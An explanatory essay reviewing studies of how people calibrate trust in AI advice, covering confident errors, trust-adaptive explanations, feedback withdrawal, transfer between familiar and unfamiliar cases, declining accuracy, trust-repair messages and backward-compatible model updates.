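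Normally, the AI was right 70% of the time, and it reported higher confidence when it was right (45% to 85%) than when it was wrong (20% to 55%). One group saw only these normal answers. Another saw ten normal answers, then five wrong answers given with 70% to 100% confidence, then 45 more normal answers. Other groups saw between one and nine confident wrong answers.

| Confident errors | Earned afterwards | Average bet, up to question 40 | Average bet, after question 40 | Judgments right, up to question 40 | Judgments right, after question 40 |
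|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 207¢ | 6.6¢ | 6.8¢ | 92% | 92% |
| 1 | 188¢ | 6.2¢ | 6.4¢ | 87% | 88% |
| 3 | 193¢ | 5.9¢ | 5.9¢ | 84% | 82% |
| 5 | 158¢ | 5.4¢ | 5.3¢ | 86% | 90% |
| 7 | 147¢ | 5.5¢ | 5.5¢ | 80% | 86% |
| 9 | 118¢ | 5.6¢ | 5.8¢ | 72% | 84% |

One confident error had no clear effect on bets. After five confident errors, people bet about 1.4 cents less than their earlier bets predicted, and they were still betting less at the end.

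People who had seen five confident errors recovered their ability to judge the AI's answers better than their willingness to bet. After question 40, they judged 90% of the normal answers correctly, close to the roughly 91% possible for someone who knew exactly how the AI's confidence worked. But they still bet 1.5 cents less than people who had seen none of these errors. With a 90% chance of being right, each cent they held back cost them 0.8 cents on average.

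Some caution was reasonable at first. Until the errors began, every answer with more than 55% confidence had been right, so five confident errors in a row suggested that something had changed. The 45 normal answers that followed were good evidence that the AI had returned to normal. But sessions lasted less than seven minutes on average, so the "slow" recovery covers only about five minutes, and the experiment can't show whether people would still have been wary the next day.

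The distrust also spread from one type of question to the other. When the AI made confident errors only on mathematics questions or only on trivia questions, people afterwards bet 0.9 cents less on the affected type and 0.5 cents less on the other. Someone who sees an AI fail at one task could therefore start to reject its good advice on another.

Participants could not replace the AI's answer with their own, so smaller bets are only a rough measure of underreliance. The later experiments in *Adjust for Trust* measured it directly. Laypeople answered science questions and doctors diagnosed patients from written symptoms, with an AI's advice on each of 30 cases. After learning each result, they rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. When doctors' trust was low, they rejected 68% of the AI's correct diagnoses that differed from their own, compared with 40% at other times. When their trust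 was high, they accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses, compared with 8% when their trust was lower.

These correlations don't show that a particular error caused a doctor to reject good advice, because doctors who rarely trust any AI would contribute many of the low-trust cases. Li and Steyvers' later work is more encouraging about recovery. In it, people learned within 50 trials to correct for an AI that was overconfident throughout. A steady bias may be easier to learn than a sudden run of errors that stops without explanation.

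### Showing people their own errors

Showing people their own errors beside the AI's didn't prevent algorithm aversion when Dietvorst and colleagues tried it with 10 or 15 cases. But participants saw the results one at a time and would have had to work out the average errors themselves.

In their second experiment, with 148 paid participants, Sieck and Arkes tried to make people's own record harder to ignore. They showed some participants graphs comparing their confidence with their accuracy, including a separate graph for the cases where they had disagreed with the equation. The graphs had no detectable effect. Another group had to say, after every 40 cases, whether they had been right at least half the time when they disagreed with the equation. This group later looked at the equation more often but was no more accurate.

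The third experiment worked better. After judging 60 cases alone, some of the 75 students saw a graph of their average confidence and accuracy. They then had to recall both figures and say how far they should adjust their confidence. They could look at the graph again, but couldn't continue until they answered correctly. All the students then judged more cases with the equation available.

| | Without the exercise | With the exercise |
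|---|---|---|
| Looked at the equation | 48% | 68% |
| Gave the same answer as the equation | 78% | 87% |
| Right answers | 64% | 68% |
| Confidence minus accuracy | 10 points | 6 points |

All four differences were significant. The exercise gave no feedback on individual cases, so students could not react to any single error by the equation. The absence of this feedback may have helped as much as the recall questions did. Students were still less accurate than the equation, and when they disagreed with it, they still overestimated their own accuracy by 34 points.

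### Reporting rates and allowing adjustments

Another way to keep one error in proportion is to report it with the overall error rates: "The AI was wrong this time. It has been wrong in 12 of your last 100 cases, and your own first answers were wrong in 20."

Existing results don't show how well this would work. Arkes and colleagues' participants knew the rule's accuracy from the start and still tried to beat it. But a figure stated once in the instructions is easy to forget after a vivid error, and it doesn't show participants how well they are doing themselves. A fair test would randomly assign people to see errors with or without both rates, and measure how often they reject right recommendations as well as how often they follow wrong ones.

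Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, concluded from three paid forecasting studies that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its answers, even slightly. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025) suggests that making adjustments gives people a greater sense of control, because they feel able to correct the model's errors.

Limiting the size of adjustments also limits the harm they can do. In the admissions task, the model's forecasts were off by 22.1 percentiles on average and people's own by 26.6. If people could move the model's forecast by up to three percentiles, and moved it the wrong way every time, the average error would be at most 25.1, still lower than if they had abandoned the model and made their own forecasts.

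The same idea is harder to apply to yes-or-no decisions, where any change is a complete override. An employer could cap the number of overrides instead. With the 70% rule, ten unhelpful overrides in every 100 cases would lower accuracy only to 66%. But a cap would stop people from correcting errors they can recognise, so it makes sense only where there is good evidence that their overrides don't help.

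### Changing the explanation when trust is very low or high

*Adjust for Trust* tested a remedy that adapts to each user's current trust. When a participant's trust rating was below 5 out of 10, the AI added a short explanation supporting its next answer. When the rating was above 8, it gave reasons why its answer might be wrong. At other times, it showed only its answer and confidence, as it did throughout for a comparison group. Each group had 30 laypeople or 20 doctors.

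The researchers first tested the two kinds of explanation separately, in cases where the person and the AI initially disagreed. When trust was low, supporting explanations reduced underreliance by 13% to 31% and raised accuracy by 10% to 19%, depending on the task. When trust was high, counter-explanations reduced overreliance by 10% to 23% and raised accuracy by 8% to 20%. Explaining every answer didn't work as well, and always showing supporting explanations made doctors less accurate.

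A further test combined both kinds of explanation, using a real language model, Llama 3.1, to answer the science questions.

| | Usual display | Explanations adapted to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations rejected when trust was low | 65% | 44% |
| Wrong recommendations accepted when trust was high | 56% | 42% |
| Final answers right when trust was low or high | 58% | 68% |

These comparisons may exaggerate the benefit because they cover only the moments when trust was very low or high. If an explanation restores someone's trust, their later decisions no longer count in the low-trust group, so the comparison may be between different kinds of people. In the separate tests, the gains from counter-explanations were smaller when measured across all disagreements.

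Some of the benefit may come from slowing people down. Participants who saw a supporting explanation had to wait 15 seconds before making their final decision. In a separate experiment, a 10-second pause with no explanation also reduced overreliance when trust was high. Showing "AI is thinking..." for 10 seconds before the answer didn't help when trust was low, but that delay gave people no extra time to consider the advice.

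The method also depends on asking people how much they trust the AI after every case. The researchers tried five ways to instead estimate trust from the AI's record and people's decisions. The best estimates correlated at only 0.51 with the trust people reported, and none of the five could reliably detect when trust was very low or high.

Low trust isn't always a mistake, either. The doctors got 74% of diagnoses right alone, while the AI averaged 71%, so a doctor who rated it 4 out of 10 might have judged it fairly. Software that responds to every low rating with arguments for the AI's answer would push people to trust bad systems as well as good ones. To avoid this, it would have to compare each person's trust with how often the AI is right when that person and the AI disagree.

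## Whether calibration lasts when feedback stops or the AI changes

Suppose a radiologist learns from biopsy results that an AI often misses cancers in dense breast tissue, and she starts checking those scans more closely. To test whether the lesson lasts, researchers could stop sending her results and see whether she still checks dense tissue closely. They could also give her AI advice on lung scans and see whether she relies on it sensibly. Or they could update the AI and see how soon she notices that it now makes different mistakes.

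She could pass one test and fail another. What she has learned about breast tissue may not help her at all with lungs. And if the update fixes the AI's problem with dense tissue but makes it worse on scans of women who have had surgery, remembering the old lesson well could keep her watching for errors on the wrong scans.

Learning faster also helps people notice when an AI gets worse, but it can leave their trust less accurate when feedback stops. Suppose two people expect an AI to be right 80% of the time, and the last result they see before feedback stops is an error. Under the error-correction rule, a learning rate of 0.3 lowers the first person's estimate to 56%, while a rate of 0.03 lowers the second person's only to 78%. If both are right 70% of the time alone, the first will now prefer their own answers, and won't see any later successes that could change their mind.

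### After feedback stops

To test whether calibration lasts, researchers would need to withdraw feedback from some people at random, keep it for others and compare the two groups weeks later. The Sydney students who practised with feedback did take a test without it, but soon after practising.

Besides forgetting, there is a risk that once results stop, the recruiter in the earlier example will drift back to the biased hiring tool because it agrees with the recruiter more often.

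In two experiments presented in 2022, a team led by Kyootai Lee followed people for much longer than most researchers do. *When Can AI Reduce Individuals' Anchoring Bias and Enhance Decision Accuracy?*, by Lee, Woo and colleagues, reports that 257 business students rated the creditworthiness of 30 companies on a 20-point scale, ten in each of three sessions spread over about two months. They first rated each company alone, then saw an AI's rating and could revise their own. In the second experiment, they also saw the company's rating from the previous year.

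The students saw only a summary of their overall performance at the end of each session. Without knowing which of their ratings were wrong, they couldn't learn which kinds of company the AI misjudged. Because these summaries continued throughout, the experiments don't show what happens when feedback stops.

*When Do Individuals Believe in Themselves Rather Than in Artificial Intelligence?* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2025) reports six studies of this kind, each with three sessions. People's first estimates moved closer to the AI's over time. In *The Confidence Equation* (Journal of Management Studies), the researchers add that accuracy rose steadily and link the change to feedback on how accurate people and the AI had been.

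The timing in the two earlier experiments fits that explanation. The published estimates imply that accuracy rose by about 1.3 points on the rating scale between the first and second sessions and by another 0.4 between the second and third, but fell by about 0.3 during each session. Practice alone should have improved accuracy during the sessions too. But every group received the summaries, so the experiments can't show that the summaries caused the improvement.

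Some of the convergence may also have happened because the AI's recommendations moved towards the students' estimates. For 128 of the 257 students, the AI used their own first estimates as well as past data to make its recommendations.

Students still adjusted their first estimates too little, a bias called anchoring. They revised only about a third of their ratings. When the AI's rating was further from theirs, they were more likely to revise, but their revisions closed a slightly smaller share of the gap. The later studies found the same anchoring among full-time employees, and slightly stronger anchoring when the adviser was human. Since the AI was more accurate than its users, anyone who moved further towards its ratings could expect to improve, whether or not they could tell its good ratings from its bad ones.

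### From familiar cases to unfamiliar ones

People often need advice most where they are least able to judge it. In *Trust Development and Repair in AI-Assisted Decision-Making during Complementary Expertise*, Pareek, Velloso and Goncalves (2024) tested whether people in that position judge an AI by how well it does on things they know. Half of the 300 participants saw shapes, some familiar (such as circles) and some invented by the researchers. The other half saw animals, some familiar (such as cats) and some obscure (such as the markhor, a wild goat). An AI named each item, and participants said whether they thought it was right, without receiving any feedback.

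Participants could easily spot the AI's mistakes on familiar items, but on unfamiliar ones they judged its answers correctly only about half the time. They were more likely to accept its next answer about an unfamiliar item when it had just been right about a familiar one. The odds of accepting were about 1.6 times as high, so someone who would otherwise accept half of these answers would accept about 62%. The AI was much less accurate in the middle third of the session, so participants may have been reacting to a run of good or bad answers as well as to the latest one.

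This kind of transfer makes sense when the same thing causes both kinds of error. A dirty camera lens, for example, would make an AI worse at recognising both cats and markhors. But an AI trained on millions of cat pictures and a handful of markhor pictures could be nearly perfect at recognising cats and poor at recognising markhors. Pareek and colleagues warn that transfer then produces unjustified trust or distrust.

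Suppose a doctor correctly diagnoses 70% of rare conditions, while an AI correctly diagnoses 95% of common conditions but only 50% of rare ones. If the doctor judges the AI by its accuracy on common conditions and follows it on rare ones, the doctor's accuracy on rare conditions will fall by 20 percentage points. If the AI were instead poor on common conditions but correctly diagnosed 90% of rare ones, a doctor who judged it the same way would ignore it on rare conditions and miss a 20-point gain.

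*Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024) studied such inferences by showing people a language model's answer to one question and asking whether it changed how well they expected the model to do on another. The paper argues that a model can be better than its rival on every question and still be worse to use, because people who see it succeed may rely on it for questions it can't answer. In this invented example, users face 50 easy and 50 hard questions, and without help they would get half of the hard ones right.

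| | Right on easy questions | Right on hard questions | What users do | Total right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 80% | 10% | See its slips on easy questions and answer the hard ones themselves | 40 + 25 = 65 |
| Newer model | 96% | 20% | Are impressed and use it for everything | 48 + 10 = 58 |

Feedback only on easy questions would make this worse. Users need to see some outcomes for the kind of question they are about to rely on the model to answer.

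### When the advice gets worse

An AI's accuracy can fall even if nobody changes the software. Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, gives the example of a hospital whose neighbourhood becomes wealthier, so its patients no longer resemble those in the AI's training data.

Peters and Scharlau (2025), in *Interacting with fallible AI*, examined how people respond when advice becomes less accurate and they can't check the answers. Their 131 participants sorted 216 images, either abstract figures into two types or pictures into real and AI-generated. They did this once alone and once with advice they believed came from an AI, on separate days. The advice was right about 90% of the time for the first 72 images. Its accuracy then fell to 75%, 60% and 45% in successive blocks of 24, before returning to 90% for the last 72.

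| | First 72 images | Middle 72 | Last 72 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy of the advice | 90% | 60% | 90% |
| Participants' approximate accuracy | 84% | 75% | 84% |
| Reported trust | Higher | Lower by the end | Still lower |
| Reported distrust | Lower | Higher by the end | Still higher |

The accuracy figures in the second row are converted from d′ on the assumption that participants didn't favour either answer. Performance fell and recovered along with the quality of the advice, as it would if people kept using it. Participants did no better at the end than at the beginning, although Peters and Scharlau had expected that seeing so many errors would teach people to reject bad advice. Telling half of the participants beforehand to stay sceptical didn't help either.

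Trust and distrust hardly moved after the block at 75% accuracy, and changed clearly only after those at 60% and 45%. This may be because the drop from 90% to 75% changed agreement by only about one image in 24, which is hard to notice. Participants working alone were right about 68% of the time, so by the agreement formula they could expect to agree with the advice on about 15.5 of 24 images when it was 90% accurate, 14.2 at 75%, and 11.6 at 45%.

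Trust did not return to its earlier level after the recovery, although by the same reasoning the recovery should have been as easy to notice as the decline. The lower trust may be sensible, since an adviser that has failed once without explanation could do so again. People still used the advice despite trusting it less.

In *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, trust in the automated aid didn't follow changes in its accuracy, even with immediate feedback. Over 300 trials, one group's aid rose from 50% to 100% accuracy in ten-point steps, while the other's fell from 100% to 50%. People who began with the perfect aid trusted theirs more throughout, even though by the end it was no better than chance and the other group's aid was always right.

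### Long records and recent results

A long good record can hide a decline from someone who gives every case equal weight. Suppose an AI that was right 90% of the time is now right only 60% of the time, and its user is right 75% of the time alone. After N good cases and m cases since the decline, the user's estimate of its accuracy will average:

(0.9 × N + 0.6 × m) ÷ (N + m)

This reaches 75% when m equals N. The user therefore needs as many cases after the decline as before it to see that the AI is now less accurate than they are. After 1,000 good cases, they would follow the AI for another 1,000 and make about 150 more errors than they would alone.

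The length of the record hardly matters for people who use the error-correction rule. The tradeoff is false alarms, in which a few unlucky errors make a good AI look worse than it is.

| How the user learns | Cases after the decline until the average estimate reaches 75% | How often the estimate is below 75% while the AI is still 90% accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weight, after 1,000 good cases | 1,000 | Almost never |
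| Equal weight, after 100 good cases | 100 | Almost never |
| Learning rate 0.03 | 23 | Less than 0.1% of the time |
| Learning rate 0.1 | 7 | About 3% of the time |
| Learning rate 0.3 | 2 | About 14% of the time |

In this example, a rate between 0.03 and 0.1 works well because the decline is large. Detecting a fall from 95% to 90% takes about 240 outcomes, so the user would have to average over far more cases.

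In *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?*, Strickland, Farrell and colleagues (2024) tested which rule people use to judge how reliable an automated aid is. They reanalysed three experiments by Hutchinson and colleagues in which about 240 students classified ships with an aid's help. The students learned the correct answer after every decision and estimated the chance that the aid would be right next time. In most conditions, the aid's accuracy changed without warning, for example from 90% to 30% and back. The students' estimates moved in the right direction but lagged behind these changes, and the latest result strongly affected their estimates.

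One of eight models fitted best overall in seven of the eight conditions. In this model, people keep two estimates of the aid's accuracy, one that changes slowly and one that changes quickly. They normally use the slow estimate, but switch to the fast one when the two are far apart. For students who began with a 90% accurate aid, typical learning rates were 0.03 for the slow estimate and 0.35 for the fast one, with a switch at a gap of 31 percentage points. With these values, someone who starts at 90% would report 87% after one error, 38% after a second error in a row and 85% after the next success.

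This is a reasonable compromise, because an AI that is right 90% of the time makes two errors in a row in 1% of pairs of cases, compared with 16% for an AI that is right 60% of the time. But the model describes the average better than it describes individuals. Among students whose data clearly favoured one model, a model with no learning fitted best for 7% to 47%, depending on the condition. The Bayesian rule with equal weights fitted best for at most 9%.

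### Winning trust back

Pareek and colleagues also compared ways to restore trust in an AI after its accuracy had dropped and recovered. Their AI was right 80% of the time for ten items, 20% for the next ten and 80% for the last ten. Before the last ten, most participants saw a message in which the AI apologised, denied being at fault, promised to do better or announced that its model had been updated. The other fifth saw no message.

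The update message worked best, raising trust by about 0.7 points on a seven-point scale compared with no message and leaving it higher than before the decline. Denial did worst, and a promise did no better than no message. Pareek and colleagues also describe the apology as effective, but it was significantly better only than denial. With 30 people in each group for each task, the experiment could have missed smaller differences.

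All of these participants saw an equally accurate AI after the message, so the differences in trust came from the wording. This is a concern if trust should match accuracy. The AI always improved after announcing an update, so the experiment can't show how long people would keep trusting a poor system that announced an update but didn't improve. Pareek and colleagues also compared the messages by their effect on reported trust, which doesn't show whether people relied on the AI any better.

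### Updates that move the errors

An update can raise an AI's accuracy and still make its users perform worse. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) showed this with a game in which online workers labelled 150 objects as defective or not. For each object, they could accept an AI's answer, earning 4 cents if it was right and losing 16 if it was wrong, or get the true answer for no reward. The AI was right 80% of the time, and its errors followed a simple pattern, such as failing on blue squares, that workers could learn from the results.

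Halfway through, the AI's accuracy rose to 85%. For some workers, the AI now made errors only on some of the objects it used to get wrong, such as small blue squares, and these workers earned more than those who got no update. For others, the AI now failed on objects it used to get right, and these workers earned less until they had learned the new pattern.

The table uses the payoffs to show how much someone who had learned the old pattern perfectly could lose. It gives earnings per 100 objects, and the last row assumes that all 15 remaining errors fall on objects the AI used to get right.

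| | Still using the old pattern | After learning the new pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 320¢ | – |
| Update with no new errors | 320¢ | 340¢ |
| Update with only new errors | 20¢ | 340¢ |

In the last row, the worker accepts 80 answers, of which 65 are right and 15 wrong, and earns 65 × 4 − 15 × 16 = 20 cents. Someone who had learned nothing and accepted every answer would earn 100 cents. Good calibration to the old AI is therefore worse than no calibration until the worker relearns. These workers saw each result immediately and could relearn within the game, but a doctor who waits months for outcomes would keep making the same mistakes for much longer.

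Bansal and colleagues measure the problem with a compatibility score:

Compatibility = cases that both versions get right ÷ cases that the old version got right

In the last row, the score is 65 ÷ 80, or 0.81, so an update can score fairly high and still be harmful. Bansal and colleagues trained models to predict reoffending, deaths in hospital and loan defaults. Retraining them on 25 times as much data, a bigger update than most real ones, gave scores of only 0.40 to 0.76.

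One proposed method is to train the new version with an extra penalty, whose size developers can choose, for errors on cases that the old version got right. In tests, a moderate penalty made updates more compatible with little loss of accuracy, while a large one reduced accuracy more. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) extends the method by fitting the penalty to each user, since a new error does no harm to someone who never relied on the AI for that kind of case.

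Developers may not tell users about an update. *What Lies Beneath?* (Mohanty, Lim and Luther, 2023) tested whether people would notice one. Its 252 participants used facial recognition software to identify people in American Civil War photographs. Each participant made eight searches, and the software switched at random between a 2017 model and a more accurate 2021 model. After each search, participants said whether they thought the model had changed since the previous search.

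Participants were right about whether the model had changed 49% of the time. They reported a change in 57% of the cases where it had changed and 62% of those where it hadn't. The older model returned an average of 378 possible matches and the newer one only 20, and participants could see these numbers when they compared the searches. Each search usually involved a new photograph, which made comparison harder, but participants also knew that the model might change, which most users wouldn't know. They rated the newer model as more accurate on average, so people can respond to a difference in quality without recognising that the software has changed.

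Even when an update is announced, users may not understand how or why it has changed the system's behaviour, a problem Hatherley calls "update opacity". A doctor might enter the same symptoms for two similar patients, one before an update and one after, and get different diagnoses. The newer diagnosis isn't necessarily right, because retraining on more data can make a model worse. Hospitals that update their copies separately can also end up with different versions, so a doctor who works at two of them may have to learn two patterns of errors for the same product. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) reports that Zhang and colleagues found users often keep trusting a system after an update has made it worse.

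Reliance summaries can mislead doctors if they combine results from different versions of an AI. Suppose an AI was right about 95% of 900 elderly patients before an update and 70% of 100 since. A combined summary would show 92.5%, and a doctor who is right 85% of the time would see no reason to stop following the AI. The summary should start a new count with each version, even though the early figures will be unreliable. The hospital could also test the new version on old cases with known outcomes before releasing it, and tell doctors which kinds of patients it gets wrong that the old version got right.
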